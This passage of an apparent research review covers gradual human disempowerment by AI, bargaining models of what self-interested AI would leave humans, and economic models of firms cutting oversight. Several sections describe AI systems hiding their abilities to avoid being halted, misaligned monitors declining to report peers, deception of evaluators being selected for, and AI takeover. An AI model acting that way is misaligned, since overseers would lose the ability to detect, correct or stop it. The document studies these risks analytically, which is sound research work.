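Kulveit's main objection to taxing AI is that it would make people depend much more on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state to enforce it. The paper's defender replied that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody earns wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position. This reply seems right, and it weakens Barnett's comparison, because today's retirees live in a society where most adults can still work.

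To reduce the dependence, Davidson suggested that the government could tax AI, give everyone some money, and require by law that they invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing new redistribution every year. A later government could still confiscate the investments, but taking property from every citizen is more conspicuous than letting a benefit fall behind inflation. Mowshowitz supports taxing AI but expects two practical problems. When almost all income comes from AI, directly or indirectly, it is hard to say which part to tax, and people who act on an AI system's instructions can disguise its income as their own.

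Kulveit also doubts that formal power will keep giving people real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could direct and spend, but today the king has almost no say over how tax money is used. Kulveit thinks owners and voters could end up in the same position, with AI systems collecting income in their name.

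A reader objected that English kings lost power through conflict rather than quiet drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, with these examples in mind. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Persuasion also played a part, as some aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire and came to agree that they should have less power. But in both cases the power went to other people who wanted it, so the example doesn't show that people can lose power without anyone in particular gaining it.

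The outcome also depends on whom a government's AI systems are aligned with. If they serve the president personally, Kulveit said, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. Davidson replied that officials would see this coming and change the systems' goals, or that a system aligned with the state would pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's worry therefore requires institutions to have interests that differ from those of everyone in them. He thinks they already do, and that prime ministers and chief executives often serve their organisations more than they direct them. That is plausible, but such leaders can at least understand most of what they approve, and they can resign or leak documents.

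Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the most powerful people would lose out. Like Shulman, he thinks they are few enough to reach an agreement with the help of truthful AI. One of the paper's authors answered that some of them might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power and then the AI takes over. If enough of their rivals accept it, the others have to follow or lose their position sooner. The AI would not need to deceive anyone. But leaders would have to care little about what happens after the hundred years, which would be strange if they expected technology to let them live much longer.

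### A personal AI for everyone

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt's preferred remedies include an AI representative for every person. It would advise people and act for them, for example by investing their money as skilfully as anyone else's. It would warn shareholders about to lose control of a company and voters about to lose control of a democracy. To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that these firms could compete to offer the version that serves its users best.

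Kulveit replied within days in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He thinks representatives would help a little, but that companies and governments would have better ones. When a person sues a large company today, the company can hire a better legal team, but both sides still rely on human brains, so the person might outsmart the company's best lawyer. A cheap AI representative is much less likely to outsmart an expensive one. A company's systems can also share information and plans, whereas millions of personal representatives would have different goals. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state that aims to empower its citizens.

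His argument treats a company as a separate party with its own aims. One reader asked why a company would do something catastrophic for its shareholders, when those shareholders have representatives too. One possible answer, as in the chemical plant example, is that each company can serve its own investors and still add to a harm that all of them suffer. The inequality between representatives is easier to explain, because rich people could afford stronger AI than poor people. Kulveit's group tried to run experiments on how AI systems of different strengths bargain with each other, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

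A critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what a representative could do for an unskilled worker whom robots had replaced. Good advice doesn't help much if the client has nothing to bargain with. The critic also thought the timing was wrong, because governments and large companies have better experts while AI is too weak to replace human skill, and most people will already have lost their influence by the time it is strong enough. Another commenter thought this treated the powerful as a single group, when they compete with each other and some would find it useful to defend ordinary people. Representatives could probably protect the power that clients still have when they first get representation, but couldn't give them much more.

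Duvenaud thought the main uncertainty was whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Countries in an arms race might use AI diplomats to end it, or the diplomats might find cleverer threats and refuse any deal that could weaken their side later. He compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys, and some monkeys own index funds. But other humans keep bidding for the land and taxing it, so the monkeys have to sell, and they eventually run out of money paying rent. Davidson objected to a similar comparison because no part of the human economy is organised to serve monkeys, whereas a large part of an AI economy would serve people as long as they had money to spend.

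Representatives are also useful only if they tell the truth and people want to hear it. In a scenario Davidson imagined to test his own view, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them. Companies stop offering systems that talk frankly about long-term risks, because the answers make the companies look bad. People come to think it's fine for AI systems to pursue their own projects, and eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce. Leaders feel no urgency because nobody is dying. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He thought AI systems would have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that this honesty might well carry over to other subjects.

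Kulveit also objected that the economic arguments take people's preferences as given. Ownership lets people get what they want, but culture shapes what they want, and AI may soon produce most culture. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have very little money but influence what Elon Musk believes. A reader countered that there is a limit to how engaging anything can be. Even if groups that favour human control funded only 1% of the AI systems producing culture, those systems might still make work about as engaging as the other 99% do, and people would choose whichever message they liked.

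### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in each respect. Someone who wants safe streets and honest courts might get more of both from an AI administrator, so delegating could increase their effective control. Davidson thinks keeping control could then be a grave mistake, and says human decision-making may come to look like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

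Delegating a decision isn't automatically a loss. A patient under anaesthetic has delegated nearly everything to the surgeon and is usually better off for it. Barnett goes further and argues that even a permanent, peaceful decline in people's relative power could be good, because people could still prosper and AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Disagreement over this argument is about whose interests count, so better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

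People who want to keep control need to be able to take back the decisions they hand over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as surviving people losing their influence over important goals and decisions and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. This definition excludes dependence on AI and temporary handovers. People can take back a decision if they can find out that something is wrong, have the authority to change the decision, and can live with the consequences of changing it.

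When Marlow Cold Freight's shareholders gave up their depot, they had the authority to keep it but couldn't check what keeping it would cost. A second AI system from another supplier, with access to the same contracts, might have checked for them. Marlow would also depend less on its own system if the other supplier's could take over within a few days. Marlow could test this by running on the other system for one weekend a year, as hospitals test their backup generators.

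Neither precaution would stop customers leaving for cheaper hauliers, but a law covering every haulier could. So a country may be able to reverse a handover that no company in it could reverse alone, if its government can still pass and enforce such a law.

Davidson thinks much of this work can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and powerful AI to help them respond. The case for waiting is weaker if people meanwhile lose the means to take decisions back, as experienced managers retire and suppliers design everything for machines. How quickly that would happen depends partly on AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and co-authors, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A ten-year pause would give people a chance to train new managers, if they wanted to.

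Some useful handovers of control to AI may also have to be irreversible. In Davidson's imagined scenario, rival countries can make fully binding promises only by giving AI systems control of their military forces, and people are wary of doing so. A country can rely less on a promise that its rival can cancel. Agreements that keep competition from eroding people's control might therefore require people to give up some of that control permanently.

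## Bargaining models of what competing AIs would leave to humans

Davidson, Greenblatt and Barnett expect people to keep their wealth mostly because AI systems would honour their claims to it. Even if AI systems cared about no one, they might still pay people for things the systems need, such as labour, chips and repairs. Aydin Mohseni (2026) tested this possibility with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* and concluded that the arrangement breaks down once AI systems can manage without people, even if the systems compete with one another.

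The argument depends on what people compare a deal with. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. For people, the comparison is with their situation before AI, which Mohseni calls the pre-AI baseline. But bargaining only guarantees each side its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if the gang burned down the shop, but worse off than if the gang had never come to town. People could likewise prefer a peaceful deal with AI systems to having no deal, and still be worse off than before AI.

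### The model

People and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and AI gets the rest, 1 − x. Most of the results treat each side as a single party. Five other quantities describe the two sides:

- s is the productivity of resources in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), so each extra bit of resources helps them a little less than the last.
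- κ is AI's capability, meaning how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources.
- x̄ is the share that people need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Below x̄, AI loses their help.
- θ is AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. At θ = 0 it depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
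- α is AI's alignment with people as a whole. AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff.

AI's output is κ(1 − x) if people get at least x̄, and θκ(1 − x) if they get less.

Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, a smaller share can give them the same payoff. Mohseni calls this share x_h, and with this payoff function it equals 1/s. If AI triples the productivity of people's resources, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

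If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline. This could happen through war, or because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The last quantity, bargaining power, covers advantages such as patience and speed, and affects how the two sides split the gains from a deal.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

Suppose α = 0, so AI gives people resources only to get their help. If it gives them nothing, it produces θκ. If it gives them a share of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Paying is worthwhile only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so AI will pay less than 1 − θ. Paying people less than x̄ would be pointless, because it would cost resources without securing their help. And people end up above their baseline only if they get more than x_h. A share that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

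θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The share left to humans does not depend on the AI's capability, κ, because κ multiplies what the AI gets with human help and what it gets without that help by the same factor. A system a thousand times more capable would leave humans the same share if it depended on them to the same degree.

With s = 3 and x̄ = 0.05, x_h is 1/3 and the limit on θ is 2/3. If AI could produce more than two thirds of its output alone, no deal it would accept out of self-interest would leave people as well off as before.

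People might not get a good deal even below the limit. Suppose AI depends on them completely, but a breakdown would cost them half their baseline. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer a share of about 13%, which is just enough to match what they would have after a breakdown and leaves them half as well off as before AI. Mohseni also traced an illustrative path on which AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. On this path exchange stops keeping people above their baseline when θ is only about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a mutually beneficial share existed in 62% of cases, but bargaining reached one without any alignment in only 37%. (These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

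People could also gain leverage by making threats. If they can destroy a fraction γ of what AI could produce with all the resources, the most it will give them rises to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.9 and s = 3, they would need to be able to destroy more than 23% of that output to stay above their baseline. The same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so this leverage shrinks unless people's ability to cause damage grows too.

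### Competition on both sides

Competition among AI systems should help people, since it gives them more than one buyer for their cooperation. Mohseni supposes that several systems want to work with the human population, which can work with only one of them. The winner produces κ(1 − x) and each loser produces θκ, where x is the share the winner bids, κ is what it would produce if it gave people nothing, and θ is the fraction of κ that a system produces without them. Every system raises its bid as long as winning is better than losing, so the bidding stops at x = 1 − θ. At that point the winner does no better than the losers, and people get the full value of their cooperation.

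Suppose Marlow Cold Freight could earn £100,000 a week with human mechanics and £90,000 without them, and its rivals are in the same position. Competition might push the mechanics' pay up to £10,000 a week, but it couldn't push it higher, even with three hundred hauliers bidding.

With s = 3, the most that competition could give people is as follows.

| AI's independence θ | Highest human share, 1 − θ | Human payoff compared with before AI | Productivity s needed to match the baseline |
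|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 139% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 123% | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 71% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% | 10 |

In the top two rows, competition is very good for people because it removes the bargaining power a single AI would have. At θ = 0.9, it leaves people at most a tenth of the resources, which they would accept only if refusing would leave them worse off. They would refuse if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their baseline. Competition among AI systems therefore protects people while the systems need them, but this protection disappears as the systems stop needing them. The protection may also be weaker than the number of firms suggests, since Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

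This result treats people as a single seller. Suppose instead that several identical groups of people can supply what AI needs. If the winning group gets more than its disagreement payoff, any other group could gain by asking for slightly less and taking the contract. The groups keep undercutting each other until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff, however much AI depends on the input.

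This harsh result comes partly from the assumption that AI needs only one of the groups. Nurses compete with each other for jobs today and still earn well above the minimum they would accept, because hospitals want nearly all of them. The undercutting result applies best when many more people can do a job than AI systems need, which is likely to become more common as AI systems need people less.

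People can avoid undercutting each other by selling jointly. A newspaper that withholds its articles has little leverage if an AI company can train on another's, but all the newspapers together might have a lot. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes joint selling for people who produce information that AI companies train on. Consumers and communities would control the information they generate and choose trusted representatives to negotiate over it. Competition authorities would clarify or widen the rules on joint ventures that give these producers more bargaining power.

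### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known argument that people will stay valuable even if AI is better at everything. Smith published it in 2024 and reposted it two years later, with clarifications, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. The argument relies on comparative advantage, meaning what each producer is best at relative to the other things it could do. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith thinks this would hold even if AI became cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do.

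Smith presents this as possible but not guaranteed. It works if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, as a shortage of chips would. It can fail if AI and people compete for the same scarce resource. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but after cars arrived, the urban land and human time spent on keeping horses became more profitable in other uses. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford food. Smith would therefore limit the land and energy that data centres can use, and expects most governments to step in before people starve.

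Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve essential work for humans. If growth requires more of every essential kind of work and the number of people is fixed, any essential work that only people do would eventually limit growth. AI therefore ends up doing some of every essential kind of work, though people may do it too. Their wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero.

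Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before artificial general intelligence. People can do well with a tiny share if AI makes that share productive enough, so this finding need not contradict Mohseni, for whom a vanishing share is what makes people worse off. With Mohseni's payoff function and a small enough x̄, a mutually beneficial deal exists exactly when s > 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.9, AI must have made people's resources more than ten times as productive, and at θ = 0.99 more than a hundred times. Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage means people still add something, so θ is below 1, but a deal also requires that what they add be worth more than the share they need.

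Whether productivity wins this race depends largely on resources that technology can't multiply. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without bound and that markets pay everyone for what they contribute. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation but can recover if enough capital accumulates. Adding fixed resources such as minerals makes the outlook for wages worse, and growth can end in stagnation and a wage collapse. Comparative advantage therefore gives people reason for hope as long as something keeps AI from taking the land and energy they live on.

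### How long AI will need people

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Nobody has measured θ, but some forecasts address when it might get close to 1. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed when AI systems might have enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing if all humans died. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of it never happening.

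Lee's main reasons are practical. Human hands are hard to copy, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not much use. The experts who keep Taiwan's chip factories running also have a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, and Lee thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the world's chip factories if all the industry's workers vanished. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is worth a lot of money, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by experimenting.

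*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supports Lee's side. Movement and handling objects come easily to people but can take enormous amounts of computation. If physical jobs need enough computation, people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and labour would keep a positive share of the economy. But Mohseni's condition requires that share to be larger than x_h, not just positive.

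People may also lose their leverage before AI can do without them. Cotra and Lee discussed a stage at which AI makes all the high-level decisions and tells people what to do through earpieces. Lee thought this could come a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hoped people would refuse. He expected such a society to need tens of millions of people. But the AI wouldn't need any particular person's skill, and if it could choose from billions of people, they would be in much the same position as Mohseni's competing suppliers.

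In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the transition while they still have leverage and keep their current deal. They do so when they expect a worse deal later, even if both sides could gain from continuing, because AI can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. In one numerical example, these wasteful halts happen in 65% of the possible later situations if AI has no alignment and in 86% if its alignment α is 0.8. The share is higher because a fairly aligned AI gives people such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. The halts disappear only when α passes about 0.995.

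People may not know when to halt, either. If they would stop any highly capable system, even aligned systems have a reason to hide their abilities. The two-period model also treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but competing firms and countries would first have to agree to halt. In Critch's stories, they fail to reach that agreement.

### When alignment has to replace leverage

Once θ reaches 1 and people can't impose costs on AI, exchange gives it no reason to leave them anything. Only alignment can then keep them above their baseline in the model. If AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people need

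α > κ / (κ + s/e),

where e is about 2.72. AI gives up resources for people only as long as it values their gain more than its own lost output. With s = 3, the required α is 0.48 at κ = 1, 0.90 at κ = 10 and 0.99 at κ = 100. The exact figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, as Mohseni points out, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

This trend depends on the assumption that AI's goals are insatiable, so that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to AI relative to its value to people. The assumption is fairly natural for an AI-run firm that tries to maximise its own market value, since no amount is enough, but it would be wrong for a system whose only goal was to run a hospital well. In the parameter sweep, no case required an α of 0.9 or more when Mohseni stopped the value of AI's goals from growing with capability.

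Growth could also make people cheap to support. If s rises as fast as κ, the required alignment stops increasing. For example, if the two are always equal, it stays at about 0.73. Greenblatt's estimate that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output is a reason to take this seriously. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only to some minimum, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. But that minimum might be very small compared with what AI could eventually get from the rest of the planet or beyond it. A low cost doesn't help if an AI has no concern for people at all, because it would still lose something by supporting them.

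AI systems might also leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that if they can get what they want without touching anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails (δ is zero) and keep their baseline. The mutualism would still end, but people would be no worse off than before AI. So the pessimistic conclusion requires AI systems to want the resources people use, and to be able to take them or outbid people for them.

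### Which AI systems spread

Alignment also has to last while people copy, modify and replace AI systems. Mohseni considers two kinds of system. Aligned ones leave a share x_a of their resources to people and keep 1 − x_a. Misaligned ones leave nothing, but monitors catch them with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what they have, so on average they keep 1 − σq. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread when

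σq < x_a.

The penalty can come from a regulator, a developer who retires the system, or customers who leave it. Monitoring gets harder if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Suppose misaligned monitors never report anyone, so that the chance of detection falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z) when a fraction z of the population is misaligned. With x_a = 0.35, σ = 1 and q₀ = 0.5, an aligned system keeps 65% of its resources. The first misaligned systems keep 50% on average, so they die out. But if 30% of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection is 35% and both kinds keep 65%. Above this tipping point, the misaligned systems take over.

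The tipping point in this example depends on how much people need. If aligned systems had to leave them only 1%, it would be 98%, and even weak monitoring would be enough. This supports Christiano's side of the argument about the Production Web, because AI systems that serve people are at a serious disadvantage only while supporting people takes a lot of resources. Still, one generous AI couldn't support everyone forever. When several systems care about people, each would rather another one provided the support, and those that give less grow faster. If any system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to x_h or below.

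Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a related conclusion about systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get resources. If deceiving its human evaluators brings a system resources beyond what its ability earns, selection favours both ability and deception.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026) describe how selection could favour AI systems that help people. Systems that share software or data centres can all fail together. If people prefer to restore the ones that have helped them, helping acts as insurance. Suppose such failures happen in 2% of AI generations, each a cycle of training and deployment, and helping people takes 10% of a system's resources. If people identify helpful systems perfectly and systems depend entirely on people for repairs, selection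 favours helping in 20% of a system's actions. That share falls to zero once systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. Even if they can't restore themselves at all, it falls to zero when people tell helpful systems from selfish ones with less than about 86% accuracy.

The insurance can also lose value in other ways. A growing number of AI systems may have to share a fixed amount of human repair work, so each can count on less help. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and people who don't check may benefit from the checking others do.

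Lo and Zhao's results also complicate Mohseni's advice to keep penalties high enough, because penalties in their model can be too high. In one example, where inspectors make mistakes 10% of the time, honest systems do best if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a misbehaving system's growth. A smaller penalty leaves selfishness advantageous. A larger one favours systems that spend resources on looking aligned, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but don't punish the fake ones.

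This kind of selection could be slow. With 50 AI generations in each human generation, Lo and Zhao's simulated populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach their long-run behaviour after human control ended. That is at least three hundred years, in which people might notice and respond, though faster training cycles would shorten that time. Lo and Zhao also leave out the companies that choose which systems to build and sell. A company can quickly retire a bad product line, so selection among commercial AI systems may depend more on what buyers and developers reward than on which systems keep the most resources.

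### If AI remains a tool

All of this assumes that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals of their own, which could differ from people's. Mohseni doesn't claim that they have inner desires. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the second party in the bargain. θ then measures how well they could do without everyone else's help, and α measures how much they care about everyone else.

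The arithmetic stays the same, but the conclusion depends heavily on who owns and controls the firms. If a few founders own all the AI-run firms, competition among them raises everyone else's share only up to 1 − θ. If everyone owns and controls a similar part of the firms, the two parties are largely the same people and have little to bargain over. The model does not represent property rights separately. Mohseni thinks that a law protecting people after they have lost their leverage needs an enforcer, so the question becomes whether the enforcer is aligned.

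In Mohseni's example, 5% of people control the computing power and supply chains that AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any goodwill from AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 at θ = 0.5 and 0.96 at θ = 0.9. Government control of chips and data centres could therefore preserve human leverage over AI but still leave most people dependent on the goodwill of whoever holds that control.

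The gap in this example comes partly from assumptions other than control of computing power. Mohseni also gave the other 95% less bargaining power than the elite and assumed that they would lose 80% of their baseline in a breakdown, while the elite would lose 20%. If the other 95% had the same bargaining power and percentage loss as the elite, they would also need no goodwill at θ = 0.5.

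## Economic models of why competing firms automate and cut oversight

Mohseni's model begins with AI systems that already act on their own goals, so it doesn't explain why a firm that people own and manage would stop checking what its AI does. A made-up example shows one reason a firm might.

A warehouse company uses AI to decide which chemicals it can store side by side. A person could review each decision for $4 and, to keep things simple, would catch every mistake. The AI makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of its decisions, and each mistake does $10,000 of damage on average, mostly to the neighbours. The company has to pay for 30% of the damage. Each review therefore prevents $10 of expected damage but saves the company only $3. Since the review costs $4, the company drops it. This saves the company $1 per decision and costs the neighbours $7.

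The company's choice depends on the numbers:

| Situation | Value of a review to society | Value to the company | Cost of a review | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 | $3 | $4 | Drops it |
| Company pays half the damage | $10 | $5 | $4 | Keeps it |
| Mistakes twice as common (0.2%) | $20 | $6 | $4 | Keeps it |
| Mistakes much rarer (0.03%) | $3 | $0.90 | $4 | Drops it |
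| Reviewers work twice as fast | $10 | $3 | $2 | Keeps it |

Better AI can make the problem worse before making it better. With the other numbers unchanged, the company stops reviewing when the error rate falls below about 0.13%, but review is still worthwhile for society until the rate falls below 0.04%.

The company could also review only some decisions. Suppose the AI can flag the 5% of decisions in which it has the least confidence, and these contain 80% of its mistakes. Reviewing a flagged decision is worth $48 to the company, so it would review all of them. Reviewing any other decision would be worth only about $2 even to society, so the company's selfish choice would also be best for society. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

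A monopoly would drop the original review too. Competition matters when managers would like to keep the review anyway. Suppose that, at prices set by rivals that don't review, the company would earn 50 cents per decision without reviews. Reviewing costs an extra dollar per decision, so the company loses 50 cents on each one if it keeps the review, and it eventually has to stop reviewing or close.

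Reviews also take time. If the delay drives customers to faster rivals and the company loses $7 of profit per decision, the review's total cost to the company is $11. The company would then drop the review even if it had to pay for all the damage. Much of that $7 isn't a loss to society, because the rivals gain the business. This is probably the clearest way that competition itself rewards cutting oversight.

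But competition can also reward oversight when the damage falls on a firm's customers instead of its neighbours and those customers can tell which firms review their decisions. In the warehouse example, customers would then pay up to $7 more for a careful warehouse.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The pay rises because workers put in less effort when they expect a careful check to find nothing, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

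Suppose that skipping a check saves a reviewer $2 worth of effort, and the employer finds out only if the AI made a mistake. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, the reviewer must stand to lose at least $2,000 for each missed mistake to have a reason to check. At 0.01%, the figure rises to $20,000. Employers could reduce the necessary penalty by planting fake mistakes, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray scans.

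### When checking becomes the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy by comparing two costs for each task. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is the checker's wage multiplied by the time needed to find out whether the work was good, divided by the stock of human experience. A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and checks the result only if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend.

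Catalini and colleagues think AI caught on first in pictures and short pieces of code because people can check these in seconds. It might take years to find out whether a corporate strategy worked, and meanwhile an AI system could do well on quarterly figures that only look like success. Catalini and colleagues put tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check in a "Runaway Risk Zone".

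Checking could also become more expensive over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If routine work falls from 50% of people's time to 10%, while practice stays at 10%, experience eventually falls to a third of its old level and every check costs three times as much. Firms can also use records of the remaining experts' corrections to train AI to replace those experts.

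Output can keep growing while this happens. Suppose AI first produces 100 units of work, of which people verify 80, and later produces 1,000 units, of which people verify 300. Unverified work has then grown from 20 units to 700. If a tenth of it goes against what people wanted, the harmful part has grown from 2 units to 70. Catalini and colleagues call the end point a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous and people have less and less say in what it consists of. Verified work also grows in this example, from 80 units to 300, so people could still be better off for a long time.

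A lot depends on whether AI can check AI. If two checkers each miss 10% of mistakes independently, together they miss only 1%. If they have the same blind spots, they might miss nearly 10%. Catalini and colleagues include a large penalty for shared blind spots in their equations, but the size of that penalty is an assumption. If separately trained systems mostly made different mistakes, checking could get cheaper along with everything else.

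Catalini and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on checking, partly because others bear some of the harm, as in the warehouse example. Each firm can also use the tools and precedents that come from other firms' checks, which gives it a reason to leave the checking to them. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careless firms undercut careful ones on price. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of the theory and leave the full model for a later version.

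Their main remedy is to make firms pay for more of the harm, through liability rules or compulsory insurance. AI companies might then compete to sell results they insure. Only companies with a lot of capital could promise to cover large losses, so Catalini and colleagues expect a few of them to dominate this business. The remedy for poor oversight could therefore concentrate power. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, so an uninsured company worth $1 billion whose AI does $10 billion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

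Owners sometimes check their AI too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that chase a measured score at the expense of useful work, and owners who can pay for checks such as hidden software tests. If all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Without a risk common to all firms, owners buy slightly too much checking, and a small coordinated cut would raise welfare. When there is a common risk, checking is more valuable because checking also makes losses less likely. Even without that risk, welfare rises if firms move a little money from buying more AI to checking the AI they have. An owner has much more reason to pay for checks in the software example, where bad code harms the firm that ordered it, than in the warehouse example, where mistakes mostly hurt the neighbours.

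### The layoff trap

Firms could also automate too much even if they checked everything perfectly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the industry. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of this loss.

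In their model, N identical firms each choose a fraction α of their tasks to automate. (This α has nothing to do with alignment.) Automating a task saves s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes ℓ from spending on the industry's products. A third number, k, measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm does more of it. Each firm stops when the saving on the next task no longer covers the difficulty of automating it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales. This gives

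α = (s − ℓ/N) / k,

or full automation if the formula gives more than 1. Firms automate nothing unless N is greater than ℓ/s. If they could act as one, they would count the whole loss and choose (s − ℓ)/k, or nothing if that is negative. When both formulas give values between 0 and 1, the difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their pay from other sources. With a wage of 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. The results below are for k = 1.

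| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Workers' income compared with before | Gain in each firm's profit, as a share of its old wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 75.5% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 63.3% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | 0% |

When there is only one firm, it chooses the most profitable level of automation. With very many firms, automation cuts every firm's costs but leaves profits no higher than if none had automated.

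Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so it would automate just as much if they all promised to hold back. Fear of rivals therefore does not drive this result. It does play a part when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates further to win customers from the others, but because they all do so, no firm's market share grows.

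They tested six remedies. With seven firms, the aim is to get automation down from 65% to 35%, or to make the higher figure less harmful:

- A universal basic income gives people more to spend but doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task, so automation stays at 65%.
- A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the choice that gives a firm the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax.
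- Giving workers a share of profits helps a little. Even if they received all the profits, firms would still automate about 61% of tasks.
- Retraining reduces the excess, and removes it if displaced workers get back to their old pay.
- If four of the seven firms agreed to act together, those four would automate 50%. But each of them would gain by breaking the agreement.
- A tax on each automated task removes the excess completely. In this example the tax would be 30% of the wage.

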